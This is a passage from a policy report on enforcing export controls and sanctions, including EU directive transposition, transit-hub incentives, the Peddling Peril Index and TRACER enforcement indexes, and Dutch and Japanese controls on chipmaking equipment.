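The Finnish goods were worth about 20 times as much as the German industrial equipment but brought a slightly shorter sentence. An exporter therefore cannot predict the penalty for a violation from the EU rule alone. The comparison doesn't show that Finland is lenient, because courts consider more than the value of the goods, and factory machinery may be more harmful than trucks.

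Germany accounts for four of the ten EU cases on Bracewell's list. It has a central sanctions office, which opened 183 new asset investigations in 2025 and ended the year with eight seizures. The office sent 15 requests for legal help to other countries and received seven. Smuggling cases usually need evidence from abroad, so the low number of incoming requests may mean other governments were investigating less. But Germany also sold more to Russia than most EU members, so it would have more violators to find even if every country searched equally hard.

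### What the 2024 directive changed

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive requiring every member state to make sanctions violations a crime under its own law. For the gravest offences, national law must allow prison terms of five years and company fines of 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Serious negligence can also be a crime when it involves military or dual-use goods, according to National Law Review's *Lost in Transposition* (2025). This helps prosecutors counter a distributor's usual defence that it never asked where the goods were going.

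EU member states had until 20 May 2025 to transpose the sanctions directive into national law. Two months later, the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of the 27 for missing the deadline (Wahl, 2025, *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive*). Germany, Italy, Sweden and Finland have since transposed the directive, and the Netherlands satisfied the Commission that its existing law was enough. In June and July 2026 the Commission sent France, Spain, Austria and Poland reasoned opinions, its last formal step before it can take a state to court. A French bill was still waiting in parliament.

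The directive contributed little to the sentences of 2026. The German businessmen shipped their equipment in 2023 and 2024, before Germany had changed its law, and criminal laws do not normally apply to earlier conduct. Austria arrested a company director in May 2026 on suspicion of supplying machine tools to the Russian arms industry, before it had fully adopted the directive. Governments that wanted to prosecute often could without the directive. It mainly leaves governments that didn't want to with one less excuse, and each of them still pays for its own investigators.

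The directive also lets member states choose not to criminalise violations worth less than €10,000, as Global Sanctions' *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (2026) notes. Hilgenstock and colleagues counted more than one million transactions behind the $12.5 billion that Russia imported in 2023, so the average transaction was worth less than $12,500. A smuggler might stay below the limit by splitting an order into parcels, unless prosecutors can add their values together.

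Another gap is that EU law requires parent companies only to make their "best efforts" to stop subsidiaries outside the EU from undermining the sanctions. *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026), a joint investigation by The Insider and two other news outlets, alleged that subsidiaries of 27 European companies were still supplying Russia's arms industry. Panov puts their combined turnover for 2022 to 2025 at €1.62 billion, but that covers all their business, and sales to arms makers would be an unknown part of it. If the allegation is right, better customs work would not help, because the weakness is in the law.

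### Why a transit hub might look away

A re-export hub outside the coalition has not promised to enforce the ban, so its government will probably compare the cost of enforcing it with the cost of not doing so. Suppose the hub earns 10 percent on re-exports to Russia worth $1 billion a year. Stopping the trade would cost it $100 million in lost income, plus $10 million for inspectors and computer systems. If it does nothing, the coalition may impose a penalty costing it $500 million.

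Enforcing the ban costs $110 million for certain, while doing nothing risks a $500 million penalty. A government that cares only about money will therefore enforce the ban if it thinks the chance of the penalty is higher than 110 / 500, or 22 percent. The coalition can lower this threshold. For example, raising the penalty to $2 billion would bring it down to 5.5 percent, and keeping the $500 million penalty but offering a hub $60 million in trade benefits for cooperating would bring it down to 10 percent.

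A hub has less reason to enforce the ban if it might be penalised anyway. No port catches everything, so a coalition that looks only at the goods arriving in Russia may punish a hub whose officers are doing their best. If a hub that enforces still runs a 10 percent risk of the penalty, its expected cost of enforcing rises to $160 million, and enforcing is worthwhile only if the chance of a penalty for doing nothing exceeds 32 percent. Judging a hub's effort accurately therefore strengthens deterrence. The TRACER index, for example, scores national enforcement separately from risks such as geography, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *TRACER Index Offers New Benchmark for Global Sanctions Compliance*.

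The chance of a penalty also depends on how much imposing it would harm the coalition. Washington can cut off a small trading company with almost no harm to itself, and by one undated count BIS had put over 200 companies in third countries on the Entity List for sending goods on to Russia. Punishing a large economy, or an ally that hosts a military base, would do more harm, and the hub's government knows this.

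### What happened after the warnings

In December 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury punish foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's arms industry. A bank could lose its accounts at American banks, which it needs to make payments in dollars.

India is the clearest test, although it was not one of the usual hubs. In 2023 it sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of goods in one tier of the list, which covers items such as electronic components and digital cameras. By August 2024 monthly sales had reached $137 million, second only to China's. That July, according to Risinger and colleagues, the US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association with a thinly veiled threat against banks that financed such trade. In September sales fell to $7 million.

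The Indian government may have done very little in those weeks. The warning went to the banks, which have much more to lose, relative to what they gain, than a state does. A bank that earns $1 million a year in fees on these payments and would lose $500 million without dollar accounts should stop once it thinks the chance of punishment exceeds 0.2 percent. Pressure on banks can therefore work even if the customs service is weak and the government is unwilling. But Risinger and colleagues also note that countries under pressure have a reason to hide their trade with Russia, so some of the fall may reflect underreporting.

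Kazakhstan received similar American warnings and also changed its behaviour, according to Risinger and colleagues. Ito estimates that Kazakhstan's exports of sanctioned dual-use goods to Russia were unusually high in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2024, which fits that account. But the apparent improvement may partly reflect missing data, because Kazakhstan had published no figures for the listed goods after February 2024 when Risinger and colleagues checked. A ban is also hard to enforce there because Kazakhstan's customs union with Russia lets trucks cross the border without ordinary customs checks, and stopping them would require controls that the union is meant to remove.

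The UAE's share of Russia's imports of the listed goods rose from almost nothing to 4.2 percent in two years. The UAE publishes no detailed trade statistics, so outsiders cannot tell from official figures whether its share has fallen since. Whatever the reason, the lack of data makes it less likely that anyone will notice if the UAE ignores this trade. Turkey is hard to monitor because the coalition sells it so many of the same goods for ordinary use that analysts cannot pick out those that go on to Russia.

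When sales to Russia through one country fall, sales through another may rise. Malaysia's monthly sales to Russia of goods such as bearings peaked at $20 million in August 2024, then fell below $1 million for most of 2025. Thailand reported its highest sales of the listed goods in February 2025, the last month for which Risinger and colleagues had Thai data. Khan's suppliers moved between hubs in much the same way.

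China is the hardest case for the calculation because any serious penalty would also be very costly for the coalition. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) argues that Europe should accept that cost. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, and the paper proposes offering China staged access to the EU market in return for an end to military-relevant support for Russia. A permanent EU unit would track Chinese exports to Russia and to transshipment hubs, and its published assessments would trigger each reward or penalty. Fixing the response in advance would make the threat more believable. But the unit would need better data than China's own export reports, given the gap KSE found in microelectronics, and every EU government would have to keep supporting the penalties when Beijing retaliated against its exporters.

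### Higher prices and lost time

Defenders of the controls reply that they are still useful despite leaks, because smuggled goods cost more and arrive later. Risinger and Hilgenstock tested this by comparing what Russia pays for each listed item with what other buyers pay. In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 percent. Across all suppliers, though, its premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war, because it bought some of the largest categories from countries other than China at a small premium or even a discount.

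The lower figure is the better guide to what the controls cost Russia overall. At a 50 percent premium, the $12.5 billion Russia spent in 2023 would have bought goods worth $8.3 billion at world prices. If Russia had paid no premium before the war, the quantity it received would have fallen by about a third, though its spending barely changed. A third is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because Russia already paid China extra in 2021 and a premium below 50 percent would mean a smaller loss.

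These prices are rough. A single tariff code can cover both cheap and expensive chips, so Russia may appear to pay a premium when it is in fact buying better ones. The prices are also based on reported trade, which KSE's later findings suggest omits a large part of Russia's microelectronics imports. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the premium, and it did not rise immediately after the American threat to banks in December 2023.

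Higher prices do not always reduce Russia's imports, because a government at war will pay a great deal for the machines that make its weapons. Russia paid China a premium of nearly 300 percent for machine tools in 2025, yet they are the only tier of the list in which its reported imports have grown since 2022.

The evidence for delay is strongest in the first months. Between March and July 2022, Russia imported about $2.5 billion less of the listed goods than it would have at the pre-war rate. The German foreign policy institute DGAP reported in February 2023 that Russia's arms industry had stopped, reduced or downgraded production of several advanced weapons. But Russia seems to have prepared for an interruption, since its imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands had tripled to $63 million in December 2021.

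By 2026 the delay had largely ended. Panov reports that the plant that makes Iskander ballistic missiles is increasing output, and that Russia fired at least 794 of them at Ukraine in the first eight months of the year. Russia might have fired more without the controls, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

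## Two indexes that score national enforcement

A single score for each country would make it easier for governments to decide which partners to help, warn or penalise. No official body produces one for export controls. FATF grades only financial controls, and the UN's 1540 matrices record laws without scoring them. Two groups of researchers have tried to produce such scores. The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) covers almost every country and grew out of concern about nuclear smuggling. TRACER, short for Trade Redirection and Circumvention Evaluation Ranking, covers fewer countries and deals with the export bans on Russia.

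### How the Peddling Peril Index works

The Institute for Science and International Security publishes the Peddling Peril Index (PPI) roughly every two years. The idea came from a 2015 workshop where law enforcement officials, congressional staff and other experts could not agree on how to find the weak links in global trade controls. The latest edition, *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities on 104 indicators in five groups.

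| Group | Indicators | Maximum points | World average | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 21 | 100 | 58% | Membership of treaties and export control regimes |
| Legislation | 14 | 200 | 63% | Statutes, control lists, 1540 matrices |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 19 | 200 | 54% | World Bank logistics data, customs systems |
| Ability to prevent proliferation financing | 22 | 400 | 30% | FATF evaluations, corruption rankings |
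| Adequacy of enforcement | 28 | 400 | 42% | 1540 matrices, legal agreements, sanctions lists |

Most indicators are worth 5, 10 or 15 raw points, depending on how important the researchers consider them. They add up the raw points in each group and scale the result to the group's maximum. They gave financing and enforcement the most weight to reward action over promises. They also deduct points for some kinds of bad conduct, such as breaking UN sanctions on North Korea, so a total can fall below zero.

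France leads the 2023/2024 edition with 1,083 of 1,300 points, or 83 percent. The United States has 1,075, Britain 1,065 and Singapore, in fifth place, 1,041. The UAE is 36th with 899 and Malaysia 40th with 882. Iran and North Korea are in the lowest of four clusters, where scores range from 321 to −188. Albright and colleagues do not consider differences of up to 50 points in total score significant, so France's lead over the next five countries is not significant.

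### What the researchers could not measure

The team began with about 150 possible indicators and dropped many because too few countries published the data. Some of the dropped indicators would have been the most useful for judging a partner, such as how well a government knows the supply chains on its territory, or whether its internal investigations lead to enforcement.

In some cases the researchers used a substitute. For example, they could not find out for enough countries whether companies can report their own export violations to the government, so they used the existence of a similar procedure for tax errors and gave it a low weight.

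A country that does not publish information may receive zero points for an indicator. This resembles FATF's rule that a government must produce evidence, and it removes one incentive for secrecy, but it can make a small state with a poor website look like one with no controls. Missing data is also treated inconsistently, since a country absent from the corruption ranking used in the enforcement group gets no points for that indicator, while one absent from the different ranking used in the financing group avoids a deduction.

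The Financial Action Task Force had evaluated only 126 of the 200 countries under its post-2012 standards. To avoid penalising the other 74, Albright and colleagues used three of the newer ratings only to adjust the scores of countries that had them. They gave Hong Kong the same total score as China because they concluded that, after the 2020 national security law, its export controls could no longer be distinguished from Beijing's. They also used 2018 figures for how often customs officers inspect the same import more than once, because the World Bank had stopped collecting them.

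The researchers checked much of what governments said about themselves. They looked up the laws that states had reported to the 1540 Committee, often translating them, and interviewed experts with knowledge of more than 60 countries. They did not visit ports or send questionnaires because they thought these would cost too much and add little.

### Good laws against good policing

Enforcement has twice the weight of legislation, but a state with good laws and weak policing can still score higher than one with better policing. Two invented states can illustrate this, if we assume for now that the enforcement group measures policing accurately.

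| Group | Maximum | State A: good laws, weak policing | State B: weak laws, good policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International commitment | 100 | 90% = 90 | 40% = 40 |
| Legislation | 200 | 95% = 190 | 45% = 90 |
| Monitoring and detection | 200 | 60% = 120 | 70% = 140 |
| Proliferation financing | 400 | 60% = 240 | 45% = 180 |
| Enforcement | 400 | 40% = 160 | 65% = 260 |
| Total | 1,300 | 800 | 710 |

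State A would rank 50th in the world, even though a smuggler would rather use it than State B. State B would score about the average of the countries ranked 42nd to 91st, and it would need 87.5 percent on enforcement to match State A. State A's advantage comes from the financing group as well as the legislation group, because much of the financing score also depends on laws and memberships.

The enforcement group doesn't measure policing accurately, however, which helps State A further. None of its 23 positive indicators counts inspections, seizures or convictions. Roughly 180 of the 215 raw points are for having a law, treaty, agency, membership, procedure or document, or for taking part in training. A state could therefore earn more than four fifths of the enforcement points without its customs officers inspecting any cargo. The only direct assessments of how the system performs are a rating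 of criminal investigations by the World Justice Project, a non-profit organisation, and a corruption ranking. The remaining indicator rewards countries with no companies or people on certain American and European blacklists.

Scaling also gives some indicators odd weights. It turns the financing group's 135 raw points into 400, so each counts for more than a raw point in the enforcement group. A country can gain about 30 points if its financial intelligence unit mentions weapons proliferation on its website or in its annual report. A perfect rating for criminal investigations is worth 28 points, the same as taking part in one of the main American or European training programmes on export controls, as teacher or pupil. Albright and colleagues note, however, that more training does not necessarily mean better enforcement.

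The deductions come closer to measuring what states actually do. For the 2023/2024 edition, the researchers deducted points from 41 countries for "government unwillingness or inability to enforce trade controls". They required at least two independent sources showing a systemic problem, and considered evidence such as illicit exports that a state had ignored or territory it had lost to armed groups. But this deduction combines inability with unwillingness, which call for different remedies.

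### TRACER's three steps

The consultancy Corisk and the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics produced TRACER. Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin (2026), in *Trade Redirection and Circumvention Evaluation Ranking (TRACER)*, argue that comparing countries on raw trade figures is unfair because they differ in size, in the goods they make and in how much they sold to Russia before the war. They therefore try to estimate how much diversion to expect from each country given its circumstances, then compare that with the diversion that occurred.

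They begin by scoring institutions. As FREE Policy Briefs explains, the index uses 85 indicators to assess 38 countries under four headings:

| Heading | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Legal frameworks | Sanctions laws, penalties and the effectiveness of courts |
| Government enforcement | Customs controls, financial oversight and measures against corruption |
| Corporate compliance | Tools that companies and banks have for checking customers and reporting problems |
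| Structural constraints | Geography, transport links and economic ties that make evasion easier |

The fourth heading is the main improvement on the PPI. A country that borders Russia may lose more goods than a distant one even if its officials work harder, and the PPI accounts for this only by sorting countries into three broad tiers.

The second step uses these scores to predict each country's diversion, which Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin measure in three ways. The first is unusually high exports of 61 categories of war-relevant goods to six countries from which the goods might travel on to Russia: Armenia, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The second is the flow of the same goods into Russia, sorted by the country that made them. The third is each country's share of the foreign parts found in weapons on the battlefield.

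The third step measures "excess" diversion, the amount beyond what the model predicts. Suppose that two countries both send the six intermediaries 40 percent more war-relevant goods than normal. The model predicts a 10 percent rise for one, which has strong institutions and few ties to the region, and a 60 percent rise for the other, which borders Russia. The first country therefore has 30 percentage points of excess diversion, while the second did 20 points better than predicted.

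If the first two steps work, the excess should contain whatever laws, capacity and exposure do not explain, and will is an obvious candidate. That would be useful because will is the hardest of the three to observe. But the excess also contains every error in the trade data and every innocent change in trade, such as a new factory in Uzbekistan that needs imported bearings. It can also make a negligent government look better than it is. If a state underfunds its customs service, its institutional score falls, the model predicts more diversion, and the excess shrinks.

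The diversion measures also have limits. The six intermediaries exclude China and Hong Kong, the main channels for the coalition's priority goods. The Russian customs records that Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin use for the second measure end in mid-2023. The number of a country's parts found on the battlefield partly reflects how popular its chips are, so a country whose companies dominate the world market will have many parts in Russian missiles however well it polices its ports.

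Corisk also tracks trade through individual hubs, using 2019 to 2021 as the normal level and treating a rise of more than 20 percent as excessive. It has a separate model for Turkey and the UAE. For the last quarter of 2025, it found "massive growth" in the UAE's imports from the United States, Japan, France and Italy, among others. Investigators can use this estimate to decide where to look, but it covers all goods and doesn't show that any of them went on to Russia.

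Björtvedt and Perrotta Berlin acknowledge the main weakness of their index, which is that it reflects "institutional configuration, not observed enforcement". Some indicators rarely or never change, so the index may miss a country's recent improvement. They also say that three years of data, from 2022 to 2024, are too few for stable estimates.

### Do high scores mean less diversion?

The Institute published the 2021/2022 edition of the PPI five months before the invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion tested the index. *A Strategic Challenge* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) examined 31 countries with a role in supplying Russia. BIS had named 17 of them as common transshipment points, and the Institute added Estonia, Finland and Latvia. Seven others, including Germany and Japan, made dual-use goods that ended up in Russian military programmes. Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Syria had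 sent Russia weapons or other military equipment.

These countries averaged 728 points, against a world average of 546, which suggests that high scores do not prevent diversion. Even the 17 transshipment points scored above the world average in all five groups.

Part of the explanation is that countries that make and ship little have few goods to divert, and they also tend to have weak export controls because they have not needed strong ones. None of the 31 came from the PPI's third tier, the 86 countries with the least potential as suppliers or hubs. A fair test would compare countries with similar potential to supply or ship goods.

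The 2023 study allows a rough version of that test. With Belarus, Iran and North Korea left out, 20 of the 31 countries belong to the top tier of potential suppliers. The ten of these on BIS's list of transshipment points averaged 740 points, and the other ten averaged about 982. That gap is too large to be noise, and it suggests that the score does carry information about diversion among industrial states.

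However, the score may be measuring political alignment instead. All ten countries in the group with the higher average had joined the export bans on Russia, but only Taiwan had done so in the other group. India and Brazil had not promised to stop the trade, so their goods could reach Russia without any failure of enforcement. The PPI also gives points for membership of regimes and treaties that Western states largely built. It is more useful to compare a state that has made a promise with others that made the same one, and the PPI does less well in that comparison. Estonia, Finland and Latvia all scored above the average for the 20 countries, although the Institute had identified them as transshipment countries. Latvia now ranks sixth in the world, yet in KSE's trade data it was among the coalition members slowest to leave the Russian market.

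The enforcement scores are a little more informative than the totals. Seven of the 17 transshipment hubs on BIS's list (China, Brazil, India, Turkey, Uzbekistan, Armenia and Nicaragua) earned less than half of the enforcement points, despite relatively high marks for legislation. Albright and colleagues see a gap between passing laws and being able, or wanting, to enforce them. But the other ten hubs apparently scored at least half, and the UAE and Singapore also had above-average totals for the list.

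TRACER should eventually provide a better test, because it compares institutional scores with trade and accounts for geography. So far the evidence is thin. An earlier presentation, *Three years of sanction evasion analysis* (Bjørtvedt, 2025), looked at 17 Western and eight other countries and reported some preliminary correlations between regulatory qualities and less evasion. The qualities considered included customs capacity, control of corruption, long prison terms, and many convictions and fines.

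With 13 such qualities and only 25 countries, some correlations could appear by luck. If none of the 13 mattered and they were independent of one another, there would be about a 49 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

On present evidence, a very low score is a good reason to be cautious about a partner, but a high score is only weak grounds for trust. Albright and colleagues similarly say of their own index that ranking among the leading countries does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

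### The Philippines climbs 37 places

Governments also have reasons to raise their scores. Albright and colleagues propose that supplier countries threaten to label uncooperative hubs "destinations of diversion concern", which would bring more licence requirements and checks, and suggest using the PPI to help choose the hubs. BIS drafted such a category in 2007 with the hubs Khan had used in mind. According to the Institute, BIS never had to finish the rule because the targeted countries created control systems. The UAE's 2007 law fits that account, but illicit trade continued there, so the threat seems to have been more effective at getting laws passed than at reducing smuggling.

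The Philippines shows how much a score can rise in a short time. It moved from 86th place with 482 points to 49th with 755 in the 2021/2022 edition, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. The world average rose by only 57 points. The trade department welcomed the result, and an official said it would probably improve the country's image as a secure place to make and export strategic goods. The country's 2015 Strategic Trade Management Act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, and created an office to manage them.

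New laws alone cannot explain the rise. The Philippines earned 87 percent of the points for legislation, or about 174, so even if it had started with none, at least 99 of the 273 extra points must have come from other groups. It earned 71 percent of the points for enforcement, or about 284, which looks like a sign of better policing.

But the enforcement score of 71 percent could have come entirely from laws, agencies, memberships, documents and training. Under the following edition's indicators, these can supply 180 raw points, and 71 percent takes only about 153. The Philippines may well have improved its enforcement, since running a permit system takes more than a statute, but the score cannot confirm it. Figures for refused permits, inspected shipments and prosecutions would be better evidence.

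A country's rank can also change little when its score changes a lot. In the 2023/2024 edition, the Philippines gained another 52 points but moved up only one place, because other countries had improved too. It gained those points despite a deduction for alleged military-related cooperation with North Korea, based on reports by a UN panel of experts. Under the index's rules, that deduction was at least 28 points. A country can earn slightly more than 28 points by mentioning proliferation on a financial agency's website.

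The Institute's advice to governments also shows how a score can rise without any change at the port. *The Peddling Peril Index* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper, recommended that governments concentrate on 24 high-impact indicators, work with FATF and send more detailed reports to the 1540 Committee. It found that 31 countries had raised their financing scores between 2019 and 2021 by complying better with FATF standards. Most of this advice is sound, since following it gives a government better laws and more contact with foreign agencies. But a donor that uses the score to measure the success of its aid, as the paper suggests, may end up paying for reports that don't improve enforcement at the port.

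### What the indexes would miss for AI chips

Albright and colleagues built the PPI mainly around nuclear goods. To earn full points for a comprehensive export control law, a state needs a list that covers the Nuclear Suppliers Group's items, but it doesn't need to control AI chips. Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia can therefore rank in the top 40 regardless of their rules on AI servers.

Some of the PPI's indicators, such as those on transshipment and catch-all controls, would still be useful. A public register of companies' real owners, which earns a country about 30 points, would help officials discover when a buyer in a free trade zone belongs to a forbidden parent company.

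Neither index covers rented computing power. The PPI's closest indicator, on intangible technology transfer, covers software, designs, technical help and the like, but someone can rent time on a chip without receiving any of these. TRACER's measures of diversion depend on goods moving or parts turning up in weapons, so they would not detect a change in who rents a chip.

TRACER's approach to trade could flag legitimate imports and miss violations. Suppose a hub that imported $200 million of servers a year from 2019 to 2021 opens a large data centre and imports $2 billion in a year. A model with a 20 percent threshold would flag this tenfold increase as suspicious, even if every server stays in the centre and serves local hospitals. If the owner later rents the whole centre to a forbidden customer, the trade figures will not change.

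A useful index for AI controls would need different indicators, such as whether the law covers remote access, whether officials can demand customer records and usage logs from a data centre, and whether they have staff who can interpret them. Diversion would also be harder to measure. KSE and Corisk can study Russia's imports from outside because customs services and trading partners record goods. The records of who used a chip belong to the company that rents it out, so researchers could not repeat TRACER's comparison of predicted and actual diversion for compute unless companies or governments gave them access.

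## Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan are close allies of the United States, with experienced licensing offices and working courts. Yet both restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment later, and less, than the United States wanted.

### Why the machines matter

A country that cannot buy advanced AI chips can try to make its own, but it needs chipmaking equipment. The hardest machines to replace are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which manufacturers need for cutting-edge AI chips. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, as do the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, makes other tools for chip factories. If only the United States restricted such equipment,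 Chinese chipmakers could buy much of what they needed from these four companies.

American pressure on the Dutch began before the AI chip controls. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded the Dutch government to restrict EUV machines by showing its leaders classified intelligence. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch also had their own security worries. A 2020 internal defence ministry memo concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology made it more likely that a NATO member would one day face advanced weapons.

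### What each government agreed in 2023

The United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It reportedly reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands early the next year, and in March 2023 both countries announced plans for their own controls. Japan would require export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands would require them for equipment that included some deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines.

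Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch trade minister called the policy "country-neutral" and said officials would judge each application separately. American officials generally presume that they should deny applications to send controlled chips to China, but Reuters reported that Japan would not start from that presumption. The American rule is therefore close to a ban, while Dutch and Japanese officials could approve many sales under theirs.

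Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, described three further gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which Americans could no longer do. Neither ally would adopt a list of forbidden buyers like the Entity List, or specifically control supplies to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

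### Which powers the allies have

Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston's March 2025 CSIS survey of allied laws compares the main American tools with those of six other jurisdictions.

| | Controls on items outside the international lists | List of forbidden buyers | Foreign direct product rule | Limits on citizens' help to foreign chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including China-wide controls | Yes, including Chinese AI and chip companies | Yes | Yes, for advanced chipmaking in China |
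| European Union | Cannot require them, but member states may adopt them | Only through sanctions | No | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, used for chip equipment in 2023 | Only through sanctions | No | Same as the EU |
| Germany | Yes, used for chip equipment in 2024 | Only through sanctions | No | Same as the EU |
| Japan | Yes, used for chip equipment in 2023 | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
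| South Korea | Possible since a 2024 amendment, but not yet used for advanced chips | Only parties under UN sanctions | No | Only for weapons of mass destruction, though a separate law protects industrial secrets |
| Taiwan | Yes, including controls on 12 categories of equipment for China | Yes | No | None in export control law, but other laws restrict travel and investment |

Only the first column is mostly full, but the Netherlands and Japan had enough legal authority to act in 2023 without waiting for Wassenaar's members to agree. The Dutch relied on an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan relied on its 1949 trade law, which it had strengthened after the Toshiba scandal.

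Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal authority was not the whole explanation, and the limits on citizens are the best example. EU law already lets governments restrict services connected with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS decided that helping China make advanced chips could count as support for such weapons. European governments could read their own law the same way, so Allen and Goldston treat the narrower reading as a political choice. Allied officials also told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, governments imposed restrictions under existing laws they had previously thought insufficient.

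The argument is weaker for the other American tools. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 members, so a single government cannot use them to block a particular Chinese company. Most allies would probably need new laws to control goods that their companies make abroad. It seems the allies could have controlled more equipment and services under their existing laws, but could not have copied the whole American system.

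Taiwan's experience suggests that broad powers are not enough either. The government has a list of forbidden buyers and some controls aimed at China, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, officially stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Yet in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found TSMC-made components in a Huawei AI chip, and the US Commerce Department opened an investigation.

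### The cost of announcing early

Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, four and six months after the announcements. Chinese companies used the time to stock up. The Financial Times, which analysed Chinese customs data, found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

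That is an increase of 72 percent, or $2.1 billion. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because China was expanding its chip industry, and the total may include equipment that neither ally meant to control. But the comparison leaves out purchases in April, May and August. The delay also had lasting effects, since a chipmaker can use a machine for years.

Later Dutch measures came into force much faster. Controls on more DUV machines, announced on 6 September 2024, took effect the next day. In January 2025 the government added measuring and testing equipment, effective 1 April, about eleven weeks later. The first round needed a new regulation, while the January 2025 round only extended that regulation's annex, so the two are not fully comparable. Still, the later measures suggest that a government determined to prevent stockpiling can leave buyers very little time.

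### Firms that move production abroad

Controls that cover only exports can also fail after they take effect. In July 2019, during a trade dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals there. Chipmakers use these materials, and South Korea is the largest supplier of memory chips. A World Bank analysis later found that Japanese companies had moved production of the controlled chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries.

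This was legal because the controls covered exports from Japan but not what Japanese companies made elsewhere. A Japanese version of the foreign direct product rule could have covered chemicals that the subsidiaries made with Japanese technology. Without one, the supply could have continued even if Japan's licensing officers had enforced the controls perfectly.

Makers of chipmaking equipment could also try to avoid controls by moving production abroad, but not all would find it easy. Lithography machines depend on specialised suppliers, such as Germany's Carl Zeiss, which makes optical components for ASML's EUV machines, so moving their assembly would be slow and expensive. Production of spare parts and simpler tools looks easier to move. Before October 2022, Chinese companies got around US controls in a similar way, obtaining controlled American equipment and parts through partners based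 in other countries.

### Budgets, staff and workload

Public evidence on the allies' enforcement capacity is limited. Allen and Goldston compare agencies by budget, which only roughly indicates how many licensing officers and investigators each agency employs. BIS received $222.4 million in the 2024 fiscal year, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export control office, BAFA, in 2025.

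Germany spends more than the United States relative to the size of its economy, which is roughly a sixth as large. The comparison is rough, because BAFA also has other jobs, including energy grants, and BIS has to enforce rules that reach into other countries.

Staff totals would also be hard to compare because governments divide the work differently. In Japan, three divisions of the trade ministry handle policy, licensing and company inspections. South Korea splits licensing among a trade ministry, a defence agency and a nuclear regulator, with support from a separate institute. In the Netherlands, the Central Import and Export Office processes applications. The European Commission gives administrative support but does not process licences, investigate companies or prosecute anyone.

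The United States has its own capacity problems. BIS's licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for the work has stayed about flat after inflation. In March 2024 the head of the agency told Congress that staff relied on systems dating from 2006 and 2008. A year later the Justice Department disbanded a unit it had created to prosecute companies for sanctions and export control violations.

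The Dutch were probably not held back by a lack of enforcement capacity. ASML makes the machines that matter most, and its lithography machines are too large to hide in other cargo, so a small licensing office with some good engineers could follow its sales. Spare parts would be harder to track because they are easier to ship unnoticed.

### Why the partners hold back

The most obvious reason is commercial loss. China bought about half of the chipmaking equipment that Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024. It provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and should provide about 20 percent in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). South Korea sent about 60 percent of its chip exports to buyers in China in 2022, though these included foreign companies, such as Apple, that assemble products there.

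Partners also fear retaliation. When the Netherlands moved closer to the American position, China's ambassador warned that his country "won't just swallow this". In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has also given itself a power like the US foreign direct product rule, so it could try to restrict foreign goods made with Chinese technology. A Dutch or Japanese minister has to weigh a definite loss of sales and a possible loss of materials against a security benefit that depends on what other countries do.

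Former US officials have said that allied governments did not really understand why Washington had imposed its controls on China. Allen and Goldston therefore think the United States should mainly try to persuade its allies. Changes in American policy make that harder. Washington asks allies to give up equipment sales but still allows Nvidia's H200 AI chips into China case by case, although Nvidia has stopped selling them there. The administration that took office in January 2025 also dropped its predecessor's system for licensing AI chips by country, which had already annoyed EU governments whose purchases it limited.

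ASML argues that the controls defeat their own purpose. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools sooner. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but it may be right that the controls give Chinese firms more reason to develop their own tools. Supporters can accept this and still argue that years of delay are worthwhile while AI is advancing quickly.

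The Netherlands and Japan have continued to cooperate. Both tightened their controls again in 2024 and announced further controls in January 2025. But their resistance has grown as the requests have become more expensive to meet, which fits the view of Downs and colleagues that deeper commitments are harder to keep.

### Servicing machines already in China

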